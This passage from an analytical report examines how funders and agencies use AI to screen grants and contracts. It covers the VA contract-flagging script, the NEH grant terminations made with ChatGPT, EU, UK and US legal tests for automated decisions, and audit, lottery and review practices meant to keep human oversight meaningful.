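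Other Italian litigation over AI in tenders concerns the use of AI in what bidders offer. In March 2025 the regional administrative court in Lazio ruled on a tender for cleaning services in the national health system, run by Consip, the state's central purchasing company. The technical offer at issue included the use of AI systems, and one question was how far judges can review an authority's discretionary marks for such an offer. Neither judgment gives a clear rule on letting AI decide the marks.

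### The "munchable" contracts

The best-documented recent case of a language model sorting public contracts comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). The department used the model to help decide which existing contracts to cancel, not to compare bids. The task was still similar to screening, because the model processed a large number of documents and produced a list for officials to act on.

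In February 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to review their contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer without healthcare or government experience, joined the VA on 17 March for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then led. The next day, with help from AI, he wrote the first version of a script that flagged contracts. ProPublica (2025) obtained the script and the list of contracts it flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all called the script flawed.

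The tool gave an OpenAI model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. In the first pass, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. The model was instructed to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag services that staff could provide themselves. The instructions didn't define important terms or explain how the VA works.

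In the first pass, the model valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica analyzed the prompts and noted that accurate values were already available in public databases. Lavingia attributed some of the problems to the older models available through the VA and said that VA staff later corrected the errors. But the script left out some pages, so a newer model would also have lacked the information on them.

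The second pass had problems even when the model interpreted the text correctly. It flagged internet services because they were "multiple layers removed" from patient care. It also recorded every detail of one contract as "not found" and flagged it anyway, on the assumption that it covered administrative support. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. A screening tool that finds no usable information should send the document to a person without a recommendation.

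The DOGE team also seems to have corrected the prompt only for flagging too few contracts. ProPublica found that the clarifications responding to past errors all dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought one such passage was probably added after a colleague complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough. Correcting only for missed contracts will tend to produce more wrong flags, unless someone also checks the flagged contracts and revises the prompt accordingly.

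The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, which Lavingia put at the top of the list he gave to VA employees. He said nobody cancelled a contract without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA said its contract experts and senior staff reviewed decisions at several levels, and its press secretary called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

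It is unclear how much the labels influenced those decisions. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, but this doesn't show that the tool caused the cancellations. The VA had announced 585 cancellations on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia started, so his tool can't have caused those.

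The quality of the human review is also uncertain. Staff told ProPublica that they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract earlier in the year, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Both predate the AI analysis, so staff may not have reviewed the AI's list in the same way, but they show that human review can be cursory when officials are in a hurry.

In June 2025, senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee asked the VA's acting inspector general to investigate the cancellations, including the use of AI and the role of the department's experts. They wrote that the VA had still not provided a complete and accurate list of cancelled contracts. ProPublica reported that the committee's Democratic members had counted 655, dozens more than the VA had disclosed. An investigator assessing the human check would need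 to know how many of the 2,000 flagged contracts staff kept, and why, but the VA hasn't published that information.

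## What does the law require of a decision shaped by a score?

Under EU data protection law, software can count as having made a funder's decisions even if an official signs every rejection, depending on how far the official relies on the score. Britain and the United States have similar tests, and all of them leave some applicants for grants and contracts unprotected.

### When is a score already a decision?

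Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing of personal data. This includes profiling, which means using such data to evaluate a person or predict their behaviour.
3. The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

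The leading ruling is *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the SCHUFA case, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means. SCHUFA is a German company that supplies lenders with predictions of how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after getting negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it made no decisions, because its customers chose whether to lend.

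The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability, and it noted that lenders drew "strongly" on the scores, since a low score almost always led to refusal. It was also worried that counting only the lender's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the lender couldn't explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

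Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

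Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the SCHUFA ruling rests on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. A score from the same software could therefore count as a decision at one funder, where staff almost always follow it, and only as advice at another.

### Applying the test to a triage cut-off

If a funder automatically rejects the bottom third of a ranking unread, the rejection is plainly an automated decision, even without the SCHUFA ruling. The main uncertainty is whether it affects the researcher significantly enough. The GDPR's examples of decisions that do are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Losing a grant that would have paid the researcher's salary for three years seems comparable, though losing a small travel grant probably isn't.

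The SCHUFA ruling matters more when a person confirms each rejection. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues argue that the "la Caixa" system complies with Article 22 because human oversight makes it AI-assisted. There is some support for this, since in 2025 the foundation rejected 76 of the 122 proposals that the software had flagged (62%), well short of "almost all". But the ruling doesn't establish how low that share has to be.

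The share is also an imperfect test, because careful and careless readers would both confirm nearly all the flags of a very accurate program. To show that its readers really decide, a funder needs evidence of what they did with each proposal, as well as a count of how often they disagreed with the program.

Another complication is that SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations. A funder that runs its own software produces both the score and the final decision, so the court's worry about a gap in protection applies less strongly. A judge might then treat the score as a preparatory step and review only the rejection. The ruling applies more easily to a funder that buys scores from a supplier and can't find out how the supplier produced them.

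The exceptions don't help funders much. A funder would struggle to argue that automated rejection is necessary for awarding grants, because people have reviewed applications for decades. Consent has to be freely given, and applicants may reasonably fear that refusing it would hurt their chances. A funder in the EU that wants to reject applications without any human involvement would probably need a law that allows it.

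### Applicants whom Article 22 doesn't protect

Article 22 protects only individuals. A company that is denied an innovation grant or a public contract can't rely on it, even if the rejection hurts a five-person firm more than a failed proposal hurts a well-funded professor. A sole trader can rely on it because the law treats the business and its owner as the same person.

A university is often the formal applicant, but the funder assesses a named researcher, who could argue that the decision is also about them.

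A research proposal may itself be personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that a candidate's written exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. The same reasoning seems to cover a proposal and its score. Removing the researcher's name before scoring probably doesn't change this if the funder can restore it afterwards.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

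Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it on 5 February 2026 with provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about it.

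The British rules are more permissive in that they generally let organisations take significant decisions by software alone. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

If CRANE's software rejected half of the proposals before anyone had read them, as reported, those rejections seem to have had no human involvement. British law wouldn't necessarily have prohibited this, but it would have entitled the researchers to information and a way to contest the result if the rejection affected them significantly. It is unclear whether missing out on an award of at most £50,000 would meet that condition, especially if the money would have gone to a university.

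The "la Caixa" Foundation, by contrast, is subject to the EU rules. Article 22 doesn't apply if its readers' confirmations count as real decisions. Otherwise, the foundation needs one of the three exceptions. Under the contract or consent exceptions, it would also have to let applicants contest a rejection, which its programme has not done.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. The annex that lists these uses does not include grant scoring or tender evaluation. The nearest entries, which all concern individuals, are recruitment, admission to education, and public authorities' decisions about essential benefits and services.

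Some funding for individuals might still qualify. Software that selects people for doctoral places could come under education, and software that selects fellows whom a university will employ could come under recruitment. Software used to award an ordinary project grant, or a public contract to a company, almost certainly falls outside the list.

For a high-risk system, Article 14 requires arrangements that allow the people overseeing it to:

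1. understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
2. stay aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case;
5. stop it.

Carbonell Cortés and colleagues cite the power to override the software as a standard for the "la Caixa" readers. Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias. But it concerns what overseers are able to do, so a reader who could override the software but never does might satisfy it. Awareness of the bias may not help much either, since people in experiments often failed to correct the machine's mistakes.

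Funders also have longer to prepare because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in the annex and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### US federal rules

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as access to government programmes. Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, provide human oversight and give the people affected a way to appeal.

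The memo covers effects on organisations as well as individuals, so it can protect the companies and universities that Article 22 leaves out. But it is an instruction to agencies, and a rejected applicant probably couldn't enforce it in court. "Principal basis", like "draws strongly", is also open to interpretation, so an agency may be able to avoid the duties by describing its software as advisory.

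Agencies already describe AI findings as advisory. FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants* reports that part of the Department of Labor uses AI to check grant documents for anomalies, delays and compliance problems. An internal document describes all the tool's findings as advisory. That seems fair for a tool that points staff to a late report, but it would be less convincing for one that suggested which grants to end.

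OMB is interested in a tool of the second kind. At a congressional hearing in 2026, a representative asked its director, Russell Vought, whether OMB was building AI to flag grants that didn't match the administration's agenda. He replied that OMB was working on technology, including AI, that would give it a wider view of the federal government. He said agencies would use it with OMB, and agency officials would still make the decisions. He also said the government had not flagged any grants this way, and he didn't think it had awarded a contract for such a tool yet.

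### The humanities grants case

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is the federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. In April 2025, the government terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants, worth over $100 million. The court's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes in detail how officials chose which grants to terminate.

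NEH staff first rated active grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the cost-cutting body DOGE then took over. Neither had experience with grants or the humanities. Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "immigrants", "equality" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

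Fox also used ChatGPT to find reasons for ending grants that NEH staff had marked "not applicable". He pasted in each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he and Cavanaugh read none of the applications.

The words "at all" set a very low threshold. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for discussions about the experiences of Chinese American veterans, but no for a similar project with veterans in West Texas.

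Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, didn't know that Fox had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare grants if the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff drafted and sent the termination letters under McDonald's name. The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only around 40 grants from the Biden administration survived.

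On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants. The terminations violated the First Amendment because they penalised viewpoints and a perceived association with the previous administration. The Washington Post's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026) reports that she called the case "a textbook example" of viewpoint discrimination. The terminations also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because officials had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to end.

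McMahon held that when the government adopts an AI's classifications as part of its official actions, they become the government's own. A public funder that rejects applicants for unlawful reasons would therefore find it hard to shift responsibility to its software. The Miami Herald also quotes her finding that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE employees had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's rationales made sense.

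McMahon also found that McDonald, whose signature was on the letters, was not the real decision-maker, because DOGE had overruled him and he couldn't explain why some grants survived and others didn't. But she was applying the law that created the NEH, which gives its chair authority over grants, not a rule about automation. If McDonald had freely adopted ChatGPT's list, the government would have had a stronger argument on that point, though it could still have lost on the constitutional ones.

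ChatGPT itself may have changed few outcomes. DOGE also ended grants that nobody had marked as DEI, and because about 97% of the listed grants were ended, a "no" from ChatGPT gave little protection. The case is therefore better evidence of how officials can use a chatbot to justify what they already want to do than of what happens when they rely on its judgement.

According to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon permanently barred the government from giving any effect to the terminations. Her order didn't directly require the government to pay anyone, and grantees may have to sue for the money in a different court. Her decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns grants the government had already awarded. She accepted that a new administration can set lawful priorities for future funding, so the ruling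 doesn't settle how far an agency could use AI to screen new applications.

The case shows that a court can check an assurance like Vought's. McMahon had emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to test the government's claim that the agency had made the decisions.

### What funders tell their reviewers

Many funders restrict AI more tightly than the law does, but their rules mostly cover its use by individual reviewers. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that the NIH and the Australian Research Council have banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write reviews, because of concerns about inaccuracy, bias and breaches of confidentiality. A group of British research funders agreed to keep generative AI out of peer review but allow some other uses if people acknowledge them. UKRI's September 2024 policy barred assessors from using generative AI in their assessments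 but allowed applicants to use it with care.

These rules don't necessarily stop the funder from using AI. A good reason for treating funders and reviewers differently is that a reviewer who pastes a proposal into a public chatbot discloses it to an outside company, while a funder can run a model on its own computers. Doing so protects confidentiality but doesn't prevent inaccuracy or bias. Oddly, a reviewer may break the rules by asking a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph, even though the same rules may allow the funder's software to reject the proposal unread.

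Finding suitable reviewers is a more widely accepted use. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues list national funders in China, Russia, Canada and Norway that have automated systems for it. The Chinese agency receives hundreds of thousands of applications a year.

### Why a score may not be a reason

Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions, and this duty covers the ERC. British public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but courts require reasons when fairness demands them. In a 1994 case, the Institute of Dental Surgery challenged a low research rating that had lost it public funding. The court held that the funding council didn't have to explain the rating because it was a matter of academic judgement. That defence would be much weaker if no academic had read the application.

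Suppose a researcher learns that a model gave her proposal 4.61 and that the cut-off was 4.70. She can check that the funder applied the cut-off correctly, but not whether the model overlooked her sample-size calculation or tends to score her field low, so she has nothing specific to challenge. A bare score from human reviewers has the same problem, although the funder can ask those reviewers to explain their score.

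For decisions covered by Article 22, people also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company, the CJEU held that giving people a complex formula isn't enough. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, and one way to do this is to show how different personal data would have changed the result.

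A funder could do something similar with proposals, but an accurate explanation of a score can still be a bad reason for a decision. The section on ethics lowered the score of one "la Caixa" proposal, and no funder would want to tell an applicant that. A paragraph from a language model about weak methods would sound more respectable, but it might not give the real reason.

US courts require an agency's stated reasons to be its real ones. In the humanities case, the government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision. McMahon found that the documents didn't show how grants had been selected, who had applied the criteria or what information officials had reviewed. She ordered the government to add what was missing, and it produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT.

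The termination letter quoted in the ruling doesn't mention ChatGPT either. It cites the President's agenda and alleges that the recipient failed to comply with the grant's terms, although nobody had made such a finding about individual grantees. Under the GDPR, an organisation that takes decisions covered by Article 22 must say so when it collects a person's data. For a grant, that would normally mean telling researchers on the application form, before the software scores anything.

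## Which practices keep human review meaningful?

A funder can make it more likely that people really decide by testing the software before using it, hiding the score until reviewers have read the application, treating narrow differences in score as ties, and checking a sample of the rejections. These practices guard against different mistakes, and most take up some of the time that AI was supposed to save.

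### Testing on past applications

A funder can count an AI system's false rejections without putting any applicant at risk by testing it on applications that people have already judged. UKRI announced in September 2026 that it plans such a trial with the UK Metascience Unit, a team that runs experiments on research funding. They will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the decisions people made.

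That count can look more certain than it is. If a screen loses a share p of all winners, the chance that it keeps every winner in a test with n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, the highest loss rate that fits the result at 95% confidence. A screen that keeps all 30 winners of a past round could still lose up to 10% of winners in the long run. To lower this limit to 1%, a funder needs about 300 past winners, or roughly ten rounds at "la Caixa". A large funder can pool results from several calls, but the pooled figure could hide poor results in one field.

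The trial also needs to measure how often a second human panel would disagree with the past decisions. Without that comparison, finding that the software disagrees with 30% of them means little. Recent calls are the best test material, because a model may have been trained on announcements of older awards and because applicants now use AI themselves.

The Estonian Research Council has begun a smaller trial of the same kind. ERR News' *Prorector* reports that the council is comparing AI assessments of already evaluated projects with the experts' assessments, and hopes to draw first conclusions before Christmas. Mari Moora, the University of Tartu's vice-rector for research, isn't against testing AI, but she objected that the council's letter to researchers left out:

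- what task the AI would perform, and how it would relate to expert review
- how the council would judge the results
- where it would process the proposals, and with what safeguards
- how it would check for unequal treatment of fields, methods and unconventional ideas

Kristiina Tõnnisson, the council's director, replied that the principal investigators had asked their teams whether anyone objected, and nobody had. The council uses large language models in closed environments because tools developed specifically for Estonia did considerably worse. She said bias against original ideas is the kind of risk the experiment should examine.

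That partly answers the point about data, but not the one about judging the results. Unless the council sets a pass mark in advance, it could describe almost any level of agreement as promising. It could, for example, require that the AI lose no more top-rated projects than a second panel would, overall and in each large field. Moora also worries that researchers will start writing for the algorithm. Old applications can't be used to test that, because the applicants didn't expect a machine to score them.

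### Reading before seeing the score

To limit anchoring and automation bias, a funder can have reviewers read the application and record a mark before they see the machine's score. Reviewers can then change their mark if they give a reason. The funder keeps both marks and can see how much each reviewer changed theirs.

The evidence for this order is indirect. Stanford Impact Labs showed that late AI reports are practical, but it didn't measure whether they reduced anchoring. In the MIT Solve experiment, everyone who got a recommendation had it from the start. A funder could test the order cheaply by showing the score early to a random half of its reviewers and late to the rest.

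The main drawback of this practice is that someone has to read every application, so a funder can't combine it with rejecting applications unread. It suits a funder that uses AI as an extra opinion, but not one like "la Caixa", whose readers are meant to save time by checking only the flags.

### Finding the cases that need another reader

Showing a panel both the total and the marks on each criterion helps it find proposals that are strong on some criteria and weak on others, but makes meetings longer. UKRI's planned trial of weighted multi-criteria assessment could provide some evidence on how panels use these separate marks, though its stated purpose is to balance excellence against the strategic aims of each call.

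Profiles also show where another reader might help. For example, the Croatian appeals committee proposed that a gap of three points on one criterion could lead to another review.

How much work this rule adds depends on how noisy the marks are. If three reviewers' marks on each of four criteria scatter around a shared view with a standard deviation of 1 point, chance alone would trigger the rule for about 30% of proposals, compared with about 3% at 0.7 points. This difference matters in Croatia. Srednja.hr reports that the committee thinks the foundation, with 613 applications in the two calls, is close to the limit of what it can evaluate.

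Disagreement between people and software can also trigger an extra reading. With a correlation of 0.26, as in the British test, about 15% of applications would be in the top third of one list and the bottom third of the other, which means around 105 extra readings in a call with 700 applications. But two unrelated lists would disagree that strongly about 22% of applications, so many of these readings would be due only to noise in the model's scores. The trigger becomes more useful as the software gets better.

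### Score bands

According to Mondaq's *End Of The Score?*, the NIH proposed in August 2026 to replace final scores and percentiles with three categories. The top 25% would be "most competitive", the next 25% "competitive", and the rest "not discussed". Reviewers would still give scores, but applicants, NIH staff and advisory councils would see only the category.

Sorting applications into bands avoids implying that the 12th-best is clearly better than the 13th. But it creates new borderline cases at each boundary, and it doesn't determine who gets the money. If 100 applicants compete for 15 grants and 25 are rated "most competitive", somebody has to turn down ten of those 25. Under the proposal, NIH officials would have more freedom to choose among them by weighing agency priorities, workforce needs and the balance of the portfolio.

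Those can be good reasons, but Mondaq points out that applicants would find it harder to compare their results with others' and that decisions could look more political. That concern is hard to dismiss after the humanities grants case. A band protects applicants better if the funder also publishes how it will choose among the applications in it.

### Expected rank

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) has a more precise way to find the applications that its reviewers can't separate. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe the method:

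1. Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 6. A statistical model splits each score into the overall average, the proposal's quality, the panel member's strictness or generosity, and random error.
2. The model estimates a range of plausible values for each proposal's quality, with a probability for each value.
3. For every pair of proposals, it calculates the probability that one is better than the other.
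4. A proposal's expected rank is 1 plus the probabilities that each of the other proposals is at least as good. If θ stands for quality, this is ERᵢ = 1 + Σ P(θₖ ≥ θᵢ), summed over every other proposal k.
5. The foundation draws a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford.
6. It gives each proposal a 50% credible interval, which has a 50% chance of containing the true rank. Proposals whose interval overlaps the line can go into a lottery, unless there is enough money for all of them.

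In a hypothetical example, four proposals compete for two grants. Each proposal's quality is estimated relative to the average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

| Proposal | Estimated quality | Expected rank | 50% interval for rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | Funded |
| B | +0.3 | 2.3 | 2 to 3 | Lottery |
| C | +0.2 | 2.5 | 2 to 3 | Lottery |
| D | −1.4 | 4.0 | 4 | Rejected |

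There is a 92% chance that A is better than B, a 41% chance that C is, and almost no chance that D is. B's expected rank is therefore 1 + 0.92 + 0.41 = 2.33. Ordinary ranks would put B second, C third and D fourth, with equal gaps between them. By expected rank, B and C are nearly tied and D is far behind, so the foundation funds A and draws lots between B and C for the other grant.

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to scores from a 2020 fellowship call. Two referees had already sorted the applications, and five panels had discussed the 79 in the middle group. Three panels would have needed no lottery. The medicine panel and the science and engineering panel would each have drawn lots among four proposals for two grants. In total, a draw would have decided the outcome for only 8 of the 79 proposals and allocated 4 of the 32 grants.

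The lotteries are this small partly because the foundation chose a 50% interval. Heyard and colleagues call this a political choice, made because lotteries are controversial. On a bell curve, a 95% interval would be nearly three times as wide, so many more proposals would enter the lottery. Some proposals rejected outright under the 50% interval could easily belong above the funding line.

The method ranks proposals slightly better than simple averages do. In a simulation with 50 proposals and ten panel members, the typical error fell from about 2.1 places to 1.9. Correcting for strict or generous members can't add much when everyone scores nearly every proposal, because a strict member then lowers all of them. The main benefit is in identifying the near-ties. (Several of the researchers worked for the SNSF, and they invite independent scrutiny.)

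A funder using this method shouldn't treat repeated runs of one language model as separate panel members. The runs share the same biases, so the intervals would be far too narrow.

### Objections to lotteries

The Volkswagen Foundation, the Austrian Science Fund and New Zealand's Health Research Council have used lotteries in research funding, mostly for unconventional ideas, and the SNSF introduced one for its junior fellowships.

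A partial lottery ignores merit only where reviewers can barely see a difference between proposals. In the example, always choosing B would give an expected quality of 0.30 above average, while a draw between B and C gives 0.25. The funder gives up 0.05 points on a six-point scale but avoids a long panel discussion in which bias can easily decide the result. Heyard and colleagues quote the argument that the existing system is already "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random".

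The loss grows as the group gets larger and more mixed. The worry "la Caixa" had about immature proposals is a good reason not to hold a draw before expert review, but it is not a reason to avoid one among eight proposals that a panel has already discussed.

Another objection is that panels could use a lottery to avoid difficult decisions if members were free to put any awkward case into the draw. A funder can reduce this risk by setting the rule for entry before anyone has seen the scores. Heyard and colleagues would still let the panel decide whether to use a lottery, which is sensible but leaves some room for the same problem.

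The limited evidence suggests that most applicants don't mind a draw, even though it might seem arbitrary. Heyard and colleagues cite a New Zealand study in which most applicants agreed with random selection, and report that the SNSF had received no reactions to its lottery, positive or negative. But the New Zealand applicants had applied to a scheme for unconventional research, so others might feel differently.

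A lottery's effect on bias is less clear. It prevents bias from deciding between B and C, but scores still determine who enters the draw, so it doesn't help an applicant whom biased reviewers or software scored well below the line.

### How many rejections should a funder audit?

Newman-Griffis and colleagues recommend regularly assessing a sample of cases without AI and comparing the results. The value of this check for rejected applications depends heavily on the sample size.

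Suppose experts fully review 60 randomly chosen rejections and find none they would fund. By the same 3/n rule, up to about 5% of all rejected applications could still be fundable. Success rates in many calls are no higher than that. In the latest ERC Starting Grant call, ERR News reports, 7,710 applicants are competing for about 373 grants, a success rate of 4.8%. A random sample of 60 applications from the whole call would have about a 5% chance of including no winners. A clean audit of 60 rejections therefore barely shows that the software did better than rejecting at random.

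The table shows how many rejections a funder would have to audit, without finding a single fundable application, to support a stronger claim. The last column assumes the software is very good, with only 0.5% of its rejections fundable.

| Claim about the rejected group (95% confidence) | Rejections to audit | Chance that a very good screen passes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% fundable | 59 | 74% |
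| Less than 2.5% fundable | 119 | 55% |
| Less than 1% fundable | 299 | 22% |
| Less than 0.5% fundable | 598 | 5% |

A large audit that allows no fundable applications among the rejections is therefore very likely to fail good software, so it is better to allow a few. For example, a funder with a 5% success rate might want to show that fewer than 2.5% of its rejections were fundable. If it audits about 475 rejections and accepts up to six fundable ones, software with a true rate of 1% has about an 80% chance of passing.

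An audit of this size would be practical for the ERC. If it rejected the bottom third of the latest call unread, that would be 2,570 applications, and auditing 475 of them would use up about 18% of the saving. A small funder such as "La Caixa", which rejected 76 proposals in 2025, would need more than six years of rejections at that rate to reach 475. If it audited 60 of the 76 and found none worth funding, it could be 95% confident that it had lost at most one in that round, but the audit would use up most of the saving.

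A funder learns more from a small audit if it compares scores as well as counting winners. With the accuracy seen in the British test, the machine's bottom third would average about 0.44 standard deviations below the rest. A sample of 60 of these rejected applications would measure their average to within about 0.25 standard deviations, which is enough to show that they are weaker as a group. It wouldn't show that few of them are excellent, which matters more.

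The funder should also reserve a little money for rejected proposals that do well in the audit, because their applicants have a strong claim to a grant. This makes the audit a safeguard as well as a measurement. Public buyers rarely need the audit or the reserve, because evaluators can read every bid when a tender draws, for example, six.

### Override records

An audit assesses the combined work of the software and the people who review its output. To find out what the reviewers contributed, the funder needs a record of the software's output, the reviewer's initial judgment, the final decision, and the reason for any change. The record should also name the model version, since an update can change the scores.

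The number of overrides alone can mislead, as the "la Caixa" case shows. A better test of whether readers are paying attention is to mix some known strong applications into the flagged pile and count how often readers overrule the flag on them. The 13 unflagged proposals in the foundation's 2022 trial served a similar purpose.

Testing readers with proposals from past rounds takes little work because the cases already exist. Readers might resent the tests or recognise an old proposal, but without such tests a funder can't easily tell careful checking from routine approval.

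### Disclosure, appeal and responsibility

Applicants learn almost nothing from a notice that a funder "may use AI", as CRANE's applicants found. They need to know at which stage the funder uses the software, whether it can cause a rejection before anyone reads the application, and how they can object. The SNSF tells applicants in advance that it may use random selection. The Croatian committee goes further and wants each applicant to be told whether reviewers had to reconcile their marks, and what the result was.

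Moora asks how a researcher could meaningfully challenge a decision if nobody can tell what considerations led to the AI's assessment. One answer is to give the applicant a new review instead of an explanation. Any applicant the software helped to reject could request one full review by people who haven't seen its score. If a quarter of those applicants did so, the funder would lose about a quarter of the reviewing time it had saved. Applicants then wouldn't have to rely on public protest, as CRANE's applicants did.

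Appeals can also reveal patterns that no single applicant could see. The Croatian committee noticed the suspicious reviews and the sets of marks such as 5, 5 and 2 by reading many objections together. But experienced applicants probably appeal more readily than newcomers, so appeals can't replace random audits.

A person must also be accountable for the system, because a model faces no consequences itself. Moora points out that human experts are personally responsible for their assessments, must declare conflicts of interest, and risk their reputations if they behave improperly. Newman-Griffis and colleagues recommend a dedicated oversight structure, such as an internal board. A board can set rules, but a named official should also have the authority to stop the software during a call. Without that authority, the official could end up like the acting chair of the humanities endowment, whose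 name was on letters about decisions that others had made.

### Reducing the workload without a machine ranking

All these safeguards cost time, so a funder should also ask whether it needs a machine ranking at all. UKRI wants to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031. In its September announcement, it listed eight measures that it would introduce from October 2026, and only the last one is about AI assessment:

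1. Limit the number of applications to some calls where it expects high demand.
2. Offer larger and longer grants for strategic priorities.
3. Let programme directors choose the assessment method that suits each call.
4. Use interviews and other in-person checks for higher-risk awards.
5. Use distributed peer review for more high-volume calls.
6. Test an early triage by its own staff, including rejection without peer review.
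7. Try weighted multi-criteria assessment.
8. Explore AI-assisted assessment, starting with the trial on past applications.

**Distributed peer review** makes applicants review one another's proposals, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applications. If each applicant reads eight proposals, each proposal gets eight reviews, far more than usual. If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, in line with the Norwegian data, the average of eight would have a reliability of about 0.73.

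That assumes applicants are as good and as honest as ordinary reviewers, although they have a reason to mark down their rivals. Under the British government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, applicants who consistently give poor or unsubstantiated scores have their own applications rejected. Having eight reviews also helps, because one hostile mark that is 3 points too low reduces an average of eight by less than 0.4, compared with a full point in an average of three.

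Applicants get three to four weeks for their reviews, and the funder automatically rejects the proposals of those who miss the deadline. A strong project could therefore be rejected because its leader fell ill. In a call on explainable AI for early- and mid-career researchers, UKRI (2026) acknowledges that reviewing can be hard for early-career and part-time applicants, and lets other team members do it. A second call, on sustainable AI technologies, has the same rule (UKRI, 2026). UKRI describes earlier trials by two of its research councils as promising, but its announcement gives no figures.

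**Staff triage** is quicker, and staff can explain a rejection, but its weak point is accuracy. By the earlier calculation, even an expert reviewer working alone who rejected the bottom third would reject about 13% of the applications that colleagues placed in their top tenth, and generalist staff might do worse. Staff triage therefore needs the same audits as AI triage. UKRI is testing staff triage with the Metascience Unit and working with partners in Canada, Namibia and Switzerland.

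**Limits on applications** save the most work because there are fewer proposals to review. But they shift some of the work and mistakes to universities, and the right limit is hard to set. Salmon notes that, in one fellowship call, UKRI warns it may start limiting applications if it receives more than it can assess.

The ERC has tried to limit applications by making unsuccessful applicants wait before reapplying. ERR Novaator's *Teadlaskonna kriitikatorm tõmbas Euroopa tippgrantide reformile pidurit* reports that in April 2026 the ERC announced it would lengthen the wait from two years to three for applicants who got a low grade at the first step, and from one year to two for those who failed at the next. Researchers protested, partly because the change would suddenly have barred some who had planned to apply that summer, and the ERC withdrew most of the plan two weeks later.

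Moora thought the withdrawal was fair but wants the limits introduced eventually. As a panel member, she read about 20 applications in the first round in 2020 and 40 in 2026. Waiting periods reduce that load, but they make a noisy grade more harmful, because one unlucky review can keep a good researcher out for years.

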